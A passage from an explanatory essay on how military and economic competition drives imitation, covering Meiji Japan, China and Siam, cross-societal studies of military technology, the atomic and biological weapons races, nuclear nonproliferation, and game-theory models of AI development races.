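The model illustrates an explanation but does not test it, because Koyama and colleagues chose the numbers to make some revenues positive and others negative. China's trouble also comes from the high cost of distance. Railways and telegraphs would have reduced that cost, but they were among the things China was slow to build.

Haym and Motin think that geography should have put more pressure on China than on Japan, since China had hostile empires on its land borders while Japan was surrounded by sea. They attribute China's delay to its past success. China had dominated East Asia for so long that its officials trusted their institutions through decades of defeats, whereas Japan's leaders had long known that their country was weak. Both explanations fit China's turn to reform after 1895, and we can't tell which is right by comparing only two countries. Domestic politics may matter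 more than either explanation allows. *The Late Nineteenth Century As Critical Juncture* (2014) compares Japan with Russia, which also built up its industry and army to compete with the West, and concludes that domestic political struggles largely determined the outcome in both countries.

China's history also suggests that the choice Schmookler describes, between industrialising and being swallowed, is too narrow. China lost Hong Kong, Taiwan and the land north of the Amur river, and its dynasty collapsed, but no outside power annexed the whole country. But China was in great danger for a long time, and in the 1930s an industrialised Japan set out to conquer much of it.

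Siam, now Thailand, had fewer people than Korea and stayed independent. In 1855 King Mongkut signed a treaty with Britain that limited import duties to 3 per cent and put British subjects under their own consul's jurisdiction. Siam agreed without a war to these terms, which resembled those Japan accepted three years later. Siam also copied a good deal under Mongkut's son Chulalongkorn, who brought the provinces under central control, ended slavery by stages and introduced conscription. But it built little industry, and its army could not have stopped a European power. When French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok in 1893, Siam gave up its claims east of the Mekong, and it later ceded more land to France and Britain.

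Siam's rulers kept the rest of their territory largely because Britain and France each preferred a weak neighbour to a shared border. In 1896 the two powers agreed that neither would send troops into the central river basin without the other's consent. Koyama and colleagues' model leaves out such bargains and predicts that the smallest states will fall. But Siam's method depended on rivalry between other powers, and such rivalry did not protect Korea. Korea declared itself neutral in January 1904, when Russia and Japan were about to fight over the region, and Japanese troops landed within weeks.

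### Who forces a society through the door

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made Japan the main case for a general theory he calls military-economic adaptationism. He agrees with critics of the idea that technology determines history that technology only opens a door, but he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Groups can ignore a new technology as long as all of them do. Once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

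He describes several levels of selection. People can choose what to build, but a way of life needs resources to last and spread, so it has to withstand economic competition and, eventually, war. The level above both is the natural environment, which can ruin a society that has beaten every rival. People can also learn without being defeated themselves. Aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels instead of crashing aeroplanes, and Japan's leaders could learn from what had happened to China.

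One detail in Dafoe's account of Japan is doubtful. He says the shoguns gathered the gunmakers and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. The historian David Howell has shown that farmers kept many guns throughout the period, mostly to protect crops from wild animals. Japan had stopped improving its firearms, but it had not lost the technology. This still fits Dafoe's theory, which predicts little military progress where there are few serious rivals. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, added that the sea gave Japan time to fall behind, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom to do so.

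The main objection comes from social constructivists, scholars who study in detail how people develop and adopt technologies. They find that inventors and users disagree about what a device is for, follow dead ends and settle on designs nobody had planned. The bicycle, for example, could have turned out differently. In these histories, people make all the decisions, not an abstract force called technology. Some constructivists add that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from making choices about technology and excuses people for the choices they have already made.

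Dafoe answers that the two sides are studying different scales. Wind and thrown stones cause the ripples on the sea, but someone who records the water level in many places can correctly conclude that it follows the Moon, even before anyone can explain how. Similarly, a war is unlikely in any one year but likely over several centuries, so a scholar who studies a single decision closely may see no sign of military pressure.

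The parable fits Japan well. After the bombardments of 1863 and 1864, the country's leaders had little choice but to build a modern army. They could still choose whether to organise it on French or German lines, how much power to give a parliament and whether to invade Korea, and they argued about these questions for decades.

Looking at a longer period helps less when there has been no fighting, because it does not reveal whether a particular government was right to be afraid. If competition acts mostly through fear of it, the historical record will contain people's beliefs about danger. Dafoe admits that an ideology of military greatness could then explain events just as easily. Japan is a better case than most because the threat left other evidence, including the shelling of two domains and foreign rule over several neighbours. Dafoe says that few cases are so clear.

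### Tests on many societies

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, and three colleagues have looked for such patterns on a larger scale. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013) simulates Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500 on a grid of squares about 100 kilometres wide. Communities fought their neighbours, the winners sometimes imposed their institutions on the losers, and military technology spread from the Eurasian steppe. The simulation accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in where large states appeared on historical maps. It fitted the maps much worse when military technology started from random places.

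This is close to a working model of the parable, including absorption and transformation by conquest. A good fit shows that selection through war could have produced the map, but not that it did, since trade and ideas also travelled along the edge of the steppe.

Later studies use Seshat, a database in which researchers and historians code facts about past societies. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied 373 societies from 35 areas around the world, over almost 10,000 years. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used, such as particular metals, projectiles, armour and fortifications, and combined these into one score. They tested which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next.

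The best predictor was the previous score. The next best were the spread of iron and cavalry, the size of the world's population, having a language related to those of well-armed societies, and closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia. Farm yields had a smaller and less reliable effect. The full model explained 96 per cent of the variation, largely because weapons change slowly, but it still explained 72 per cent without the terms for past scores and related societies. Contact with other societies mattered, as both Schmookler and Dafoe would expect, while a society's own size and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect. Arabia, for example, had no large state when it acquired much of the Eurasian set of weapons around AD 300, as its trade with the Persian and Roman empires grew.

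A 2022 follow-up, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, examined the reverse question of what made societies larger and more complex. Turchin and his co-authors tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. In the best-supported model, the main causes were farming and military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Together, the two studies suggest that weapons did more to create large states than the other way around.

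The 2021 data from Turchin and colleagues do not show how often defenders copied attackers. The researchers say the data do not separate societies that adopted a technology from societies whose conquerors brought it, so imitation and absorption, in Schmookler's terms, look the same. The study has no direct measure of how fiercely groups competed, and closeness to the Silk Routes indicates trade as much as danger. Its 100-year steps are also too coarse for a case like Japan's, where the change from feudal domains to a conscript army took twenty years.

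Critics have found a more serious fault in other work that used Seshat. A 2019 paper in *Nature*, with Turchin among its authors, concluded that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the result depended on treating missing evidence of such gods as evidence that people did not believe in them, and the authors retracted the paper in 2021. The study of weapons instead estimates missing values for the possible causes in several ways and never fills in the military scores. But ancient records are thinnest for small societies without writing, which are also the most likely to have lived in ways that, according to the theory, could not last.

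Evidence from the past two centuries is much better. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), tracked the spread of 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how concentrated power was among states, using shares of the world's population, military spending and personnel, iron and steel production and energy use. They expected governments to do more to promote new technology when power was less concentrated, because more rivals could then challenge those governments.

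Countries' use of a technology per person grew by an average of 4.26 per cent a year. When power was less concentrated by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the rate rose to 5.6 per cent. Over twenty years, use would multiply by about 2.3 at the first rate and 3 at the second. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. The effect grew by about a fifth when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat. This helps to distinguish fear of rivals from the ordinary appeal of useful inventions.

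The results call for caution because, although the main analysis has more than 80,000 observations, every country gets the same figure for concentration in any one year. That leaves only 188 yearly values of concentration, and neighbouring years resemble each other. When Milner and Solstad compare just these 188 years, concentration alone explains about 40 per cent of the variation in the speed of adoption. Industrial strength is also partly a result of technology. They get similar results after removing steel and energy from their measure, but acknowledge that industrial strength and technology are hard to separate completely.

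Their account of Swedish railways illustrates the process. The Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for more than a quarter of a century, and private schemes had failed. Then the Crimean War broke out in 1853, and Sweden's relations with the great powers looked less secure. Parliament soon approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

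Like Japan, Sweden adopted something under pressure that powerful people had long resisted. But it gave up far less, since building a railway did not require it to abolish a social class or conquer a neighbour. Competition can therefore speed up imitation almost everywhere while transforming only a few countries as deeply as it did Japan.

### Peoples who refused to copy

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that societies often define themselves against their neighbours. In their main example, the peoples of North America's Northwest Coast had hereditary nobles, held lavish feasts and captured slaves in raids. Many of their neighbours in California valued thrift and hard work and mostly did without slaves. Graeber and Wengrow think the Californians knew how the northerners lived and chose to live differently.

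Food may explain part of the contrast. The archaeologists Shannon Tushingham and Robert Bettinger point out that people do most of the work on salmon when they catch and dry it, so a store of salmon is worth stealing. Acorns, the Californian staple, need long preparation after storage, which makes them less attractive to raiders. Graeber and Wengrow reply that a people with so much tedious work to do might have had more use for slaves. No state on the coast was trying to conquer its neighbours, so the example shows that people may refuse to copy a neighbour they know well, but it gives little evidence of what happens when those who refuse face conquest.

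The hill peoples of South-East Asia did face states. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes a highland region of about 2.5 million square kilometres, from Vietnam to north-eastern India. Scott argues that many of its inhabitants descend from people who fled the taxes, forced labour and wars of the valley kingdoms. They moved their fields often and grew root crops, which could stay hidden in the ground when soldiers came. They also avoided permanent chiefs, because a state could have ruled through them.

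On this account, the neighbouring states changed the hill peoples profoundly, as Schmookler would predict, but the hill peoples protected themselves by becoming harder to govern rather than by imitating the states. The historian Victor Lieberman thinks Scott exaggerates how far lowland states shaped the hills, where people also had their own reasons to trade, farm and move as they did. Only people who lived near rough country and could give up their rice fields were able to flee, and most Japanese farmers in 1853 could not have done so.

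Scott says his argument stops applying after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the highlands, much as Schmookler would have expected. Scott estimates that the highlands had been a refuge for about two thousand years.

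## Atomic and biological weapons: a rival copied and a rival not copied

It is easier to judge whether a government's fear was justified when the fear concerned a weapons programme, because captured or declassified papers can later show what the enemy was doing. During the Second World War the United States and Britain raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, but Germany was not building one. A generation later the United States gave up biological weapons, and it did not resume making them when the Soviet Union secretly made more.

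### The race against Germany

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon began to think about a bomb. Some of the strongest advocates for building one in Britain and the United States were refugees from Hitler who knew how good German physics was. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many people thought Germany might have a two-year lead.

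The fear peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but it also helped Compton, who wanted the American project to move faster.

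Until then the two sides had been close. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, note that in mid-1942 Werner Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Enrico Fermi's in Chicago each had an experimental uranium pile that multiplied neutrons but could not sustain a chain reaction. Fermi sustained one that December, but Heisenberg never did. His last attempt, in the spring of 1945, used less than a quarter of the heavy water the Americans had needed for a reactor of that type.

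The German army had lost interest in its uranium work by early 1942. The war in Russia was going badly, and the army had orders to stop research that would not produce results in time, so it handed the work back to a civilian council. That June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that a bomb was hopeless and put the money into rockets. The German nuclear project cost about 10 million marks in total, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, compared with $2 billion for the Allied one.

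Popp and colleagues conclude that a German bomb programme "was never started", and so did not fail. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, took only a few days to work out roughly how a uranium bomb would function. Nobody in Germany wrote anything comparable. Popp and colleagues think that, at best, Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. But Germany had just beaten France then and saw no need for such an effort. The historian Mark Walker is less critical of the German scientists and thinks they worked as hard as their materials allowed, but he agrees that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

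Plokhy's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes German physicists' growing concern that the Americans would get a bomb first. Yet German officials thought it very unlikely that anyone could finish one during the war. The Americans were also afraid, but they thought the weapon was feasible and built it.

### Why the Allies carried on

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Its agents could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. Peierls had got a similar impression from German journals, where the physicists most likely to be building a bomb were still publishing articles on other subjects.

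General Leslie Groves, who commanded the American project, would not rely on this. In January 1944 he wrote that reports of German uranium supplies, and the early interest of German scientists, "must be explained away" before the Allies could ignore the danger. In March his scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, examined a German paper suggesting that its writers were far behind, and warned that it might be a trick. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told congressmen in February that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was talking about the race in the past tense. An Allied mission that followed the troops into Europe reported in November that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, but Groves seems to have had doubts until the following spring.

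His caution is easy to defend with simple arithmetic. If facing a German bomb without one of their own would have been a hundred times as bad for the Allies as losing the money they spent on the project, a 1 per cent chance of a German bomb was enough to justify the whole expense. By 1944 they had already spent much of the money, so an even smaller chance would justify finishing. But on these terms, hardly any intelligence could lower the estimated chance enough to justify stopping a project. The same reasoning would justify building almost any weapon that an enemy might conceivably have.

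Germany was no longer the only reason to continue the project. The war with Japan was still going on, and a project of this size was hard to stop. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the emphasis of the work would change if the United States meant to use the bomb on Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* that Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this account four decades later and did not vouch for the exact words.

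He left at the end of 1944. He told the National Security Archive that as soon as he saw the enormous effort the Americans needed, he realised his fear of a German bomb had been groundless. Wellerstein writes that no other scientist at Los Alamos left. According to the CERN Courier, few asked whether they should go on.

Germany was certainly an aggressor, and the Allies were right to arm against it. But they were wrong about the German atomic bomb, and so they set out to copy a weapon that did not exist. Their aim also changed. They had wanted a bomb to deter an enemy that might have one, but in August 1945 the United States dropped two on Japan, which had none.

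### The Soviet copy

Before the German invasion of 1941, Soviet physicists had calculated that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. That October, a spy in London sent Moscow a British report that a bomb was feasible, but at first nobody acted on it. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, gives two reasons in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*: the German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

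More reports followed, some about German work, and these made Stalin think seriously about resuming research, according to The New York Review of Books. In September 1942 he ordered the Academy of Sciences to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible (*Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence*, 1942, Wilson Center Digital Archive). So fear of Germany helped to start the Soviet project as well. The project was still small in early 1945, when Holloway estimates that it employed at most about a thousand people, much like the German one, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more.

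Hiroshima changed that within two weeks. On 20 August 1945 Stalin put the project under a special committee led by Beria, whom he also told to organise espionage on atomic bombs (*Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945, Wilson Center Digital Archive). In *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946), the project's scientific head recorded Stalin's instructions to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest way. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about a third of them mining uranium in eastern Europe. The Soviet Union did this after a war that had killed 26 or 27 million of its citizens and left the west of the country in ruins.

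The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on a detailed description of the American design, and the Soviet bomb's designer told Holloway that they copied it because they were under pressure to be quick. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) set a deadline of 1 January 1948 for the first test, but the test took place on 29 August 1949. American experts, who had overestimated Germany for years, had expected the Soviet test almost four years later than it happened, according to Houghton, a historian of scientific intelligence.

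Stalin had better grounds for copying than the Allies had, because the United States had already built and used a bomb. Even so, Holloway finds that Stalin did not expect the United States to attack soon, though he thought another world war likely in twenty or thirty years. He expected the Americans to use the bomb to get their way in the post-war settlement. Schmookler's concept of power includes this kind of pressure, which can work without fighting. Holloway began his research thinking, like the physicist Niels Bohr, that telling Stalin openly about the bomb might have led to cooperation. By the end he believed that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb regardless, though franker talk might have left less bitterness.

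In January 1950 President Truman answered the Soviet test by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb, a clear example of what Schmookler calls escalation. The mistake about Germany had more effect on the timing of the arms race than on whether it happened. Roosevelt probably would not have spent $2 billion on an unproven weapon in the middle of a war if nobody had feared that Hitler would get it first. But Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without spies, though Holloway thinks it would have taken them longer.

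### States that could have built the bomb

Nine countries now have the atomic bomb, and many more could have built it. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five might have it in the 1970s. If defenders always had to copy, the bomb should have spread to every state able to make one.

Some of them relied on an ally's bomb. West Germany faced the Soviet army across its border, but in 1954, on its way into NATO, it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. By the late 1960s the United States kept about 7,000 nuclear warheads in Western Europe. In South Korea, American protection seemed to weaken when the United States withdrew some 20,000 troops in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee then began a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States threatened to end its support if he went on, and in 1976 South Korea gave up a French plant that could have supplied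 plutonium. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), found that states with security guarantees from nuclear-armed allies were less likely to seek or acquire the bomb.

In stag hunt terms, an ally's promise of protection makes it less disastrous for a state to misjudge its neighbour, so the state can stay unarmed without being nearly certain that its neighbour will do the same.

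Inspections also make a state surer that its neighbours are not building a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep nuclear weapons, and they promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members, now more than 180, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, and to do so within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use. A state that trusts these checks can wait to build its own bomb, because it expects a warning before a neighbour has one.

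The checks have sometimes failed. Iraq belonged to the treaty but pursued a bomb at undeclared sites until its defeat in 1991. The agency then sought wider powers to look for hidden work. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving, and it tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. States that already don't want a bomb are the most likely to sign, so a long list of members does not show how much the treaty changed. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb.

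Allied protection supports Schmookler's premise that only power can stop power. West Germany could do without a bomb because American nuclear weapons still helped defend Europe. States without a nuclear ally are a harder test of his premise. Sweden was neutral and close to the Soviet Union, and it worked towards a bomb for years before signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Its armed forces had come to prefer spending the money on aircraft and other conventional weapons, and many Swedes opposed the bomb on principle. Sweden may also have expected Western help in a war.

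Argentina and Brazil are a better example. In the 1970s and 1980s both had military governments and secret plants for enriching uranium, and each suspected the other. After civilians returned to power, the two countries began to visit each other's plants, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect them. Neither had a nuclear-armed ally to protect it if it misjudged the other. But neither was trying to conquer the other, so they faced a security dilemma, which the visits could ease.

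South Africa went further and destroyed six finished bombs before it joined the treaty in 1991. It had built them while it was isolated and fighting a Soviet-backed government in Angola. It gave them up as the cold war ended, after Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola. The danger had receded, as it had for Napoleon's enemies when they abandoned much of what they had copied. White leaders may also have wanted to keep the bombs from a black majority government.

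Ukraine's experience is more discouraging. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range warheads were on Ukrainian territory. Ukraine had never controlled the launch codes, so making the arsenal usable would have been slow, costly and dangerous. It sent the warheads to Russia by 1996 in return for money, reactor fuel and assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. The assurances did not oblige any country to fight for Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

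### The germ weapons that America gave up

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. Until then the two countries' programmes had much in common. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), both used ordinary selective breeding to make germs hardier and more virulent.

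The Americans destroyed their stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and 1972. Britain had proposed a treaty banning such weapons, but the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore forbade countries to develop or keep biological weapons but gave nobody the job of checking that they complied.

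The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The Jamestown Foundation reports that President Yeltsin later admitted the cause was an accident at a military laboratory.

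Soviet leaders may have been copying an imaginary weapons programme, as the Allies had in 1942. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggest that American intelligence spread false stories that the United States was still making germ weapons, and that Soviet officials made more anthrax as a result. *Bangor Daily News' Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare (2012)* summarises their case. The evidence about motives is thin, though. Most of it comes from former Biopreparat staff, and even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top, according to the National Defense University. If Leitenberg and Zilinskas are right, the United States disarmed and then helped persuade its rival that it had not. Without inspectors, Moscow had no easy way to check.

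### Why the United States did not copy the Soviet programme

One explanation is that germs make poor weapons. They take days to work, the wind may carry them the wrong way, and some can infect the army that releases them. Nixon had been told after a six-month review that they offered no compelling military advantage. But a reviewer points out in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* that secret American trials had shown they could kill on a huge scale. The reviewer suspects that Nixon played down their value so that poorer countries would not adopt them as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. Both accounts can be true. A weapon that can devastate a city may still be too slow and unpredictable to use in battle, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads doesn't need another way to devastate cities.

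American ignorance of Soviet cheating could explain why the United States did not copy the Soviet programme for most of the 1970s, but the explanation gets steadily weaker after that. The United States raised the Sverdlovsk outbreak publicly in 1980. In the mid-1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* concluded that the Soviets had "gone far beyond" what the treaties allowed. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. The United States and Britain responded by pressing the Soviet Union to end it and let inspectors in. Ignorance may still have mattered, because they learned the programme's real scale only when the Soviet Union was close to collapse, and the same news would have been harder to take calmly in 1975.

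Nuclear deterrence is a stronger explanation. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private that if anyone used germs against the United States, he would answer with nuclear weapons. The United States had about 27,000 warheads at the time. Britain had also dropped its offensive germ programme in the 1950s, after it acquired the bomb. On this reading, the Americans had matched their rival with a different weapon, which they had invented and the Soviet Union had copied. Restraint would have been riskier for a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. Iraq, whose nuclear project was unfinished, made anthrax and botulinum toxin in the late 1980s.

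But nuclear weapons cannot be the whole reason, since the Soviet Union had them and built a germ arsenal anyway. The United States also resumed making chemical weapons in 1987, after stopping in 1969, and cited Soviet stocks as the reason, even though its nuclear weapons could have deterred a chemical attack as well. Nerve gas had an obvious use on a battlefield in Germany, and the treaty then in force banned using it but not owning it. Germ weapons had little use there, and the 1972 convention banned even possessing them. Nuclear deterrence made it fairly safe for the United States to do without germ weapons, but the country also had little to gain from building them and would have broken a treaty by doing so.

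It also had defences that did not require an arsenal of its own. Vaccines, antibiotics, masks and detectors can reduce the harm from an attack without threatening anybody. But an attacker can breed a strain that resists the drugs or choose a disease for which there is no vaccine. These defences may also fail to reassure a rival, because researchers have to keep and study the germ to test a vaccine, and a defensive laboratory can look much like an offensive one from outside.

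No war tested the American decision, so nobody can say how the country would have fared under a germ attack. At least in peacetime, the Soviet Union gained little from its advantage, because it could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having unless it admitted that it was breaking the treaty.

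## Mathematical models of a race: when matching a rival pays

The United States did not match Soviet germ weapons, partly because doing so would have gained it little. Game theory can make such judgments exact by assigning a number to each outcome. Researchers have built several such models of AI races, in which competitors keep pace by giving up safety.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a report in 2013, and a journal published it in 2016. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability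 *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is decisive if capabilities range up to 0.5 but matters little if they range up to 20.

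Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ on average. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then it only takes on an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/*n* on average. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

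If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. When the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up must drop to *s* − Δ to win. The runner-up gets *s* − Δ from winning and *s*(1 − *e*) from losing, and these are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. This is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it.

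With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas are easy to solve. Teams that know nothing choose *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and there is no disaster. Teams that know only their own capability choose *x*/2. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three. When everything is public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to 1, and averaging over all possible leads gives a risk of 5/12, or 42 per cent. The same formulas, with μ still at 2, give these risks of disaster:

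| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and here more teams make it more dangerous. But more teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger group is more likely to include a team strong enough to win safely. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

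Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information raises the risk. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, but a team that knows nothing cannot tell when the race is close. Complete ignorance is always safest in their model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If μ and *e* are both 0.5, two teams run a 78 per cent risk when each knows only its own capability and a 67 per cent risk when everything is public.

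In all three cases the most capable team wins, and every team finishes where it would have if all of them had taken full precautions. Each team has to copy its rivals' recklessness just to keep its place, and the only result is more danger, which makes this a clear case of negative-sum competition.

However, the teams in this model cannot call off the race, and a disaster is never worse for them than losing to their worst enemy. Those assumptions matter a great deal if the disaster could be human extinction.

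### When the danger outweighs the prize

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped both assumptions. Their players are two states that can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at virtually all economically useful thinking, or pause to make it safe. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*. A state that pauses and wins has no risk of losing control, while one that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning, but by less when technological uncertainty, σ, is large, because capability and speed then have less effect on who wins.

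Take two equally capable states, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 82 per cent of the time. Racing alone is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), while a pause by both is worth 0.5. State A's payoffs change as follows when the cost of losing control rises:

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
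| A races, B pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −1.14 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.66 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.83 |

When *C* is 1, A does better to race whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 0.28 each, though they would get 0.50 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, A still does better to race if B races, but if B pauses, A gets 0.50 by pausing and only 0.08 by racing, which makes the game a stag hunt. When *C* is 15, A does better to pause even if B races. The first change comes at about *C* = 1.6 and the second at about *C* = 8.9.

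Both thresholds fall if the winner gains less at the loser's expense. With *W* at 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9.

Unequal capability can reverse the parable, so that the weaker state races recklessly and the stronger one declines to copy it. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the follower races but the leader still pauses, because it has a 62 per cent chance of winning anyway and has more to fear from a disaster than from defeat. Above 3.6 both pause, and the leader doesn't need to trust the follower.

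The right-hand column of the payoff table depends on an odd feature of this model: a state can pause and still win. When A pauses alone, it has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and of doing so safely. That lowers the risk of disaster from 15 per cent to about 12. If *C* is high enough, A gains more from the lower risk than it loses by being less likely to win. If pausing meant stopping completely, B's AI would be just as dangerous whether or not A raced, so A would always do better to race when B does.

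A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches the same result with a simpler model in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In this model, a state whose rival is racing has no reason to hold back unless disaster is certain. If the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, the state may have a reason to hold back even if disaster is not certain, because each additional racer adds to the danger.

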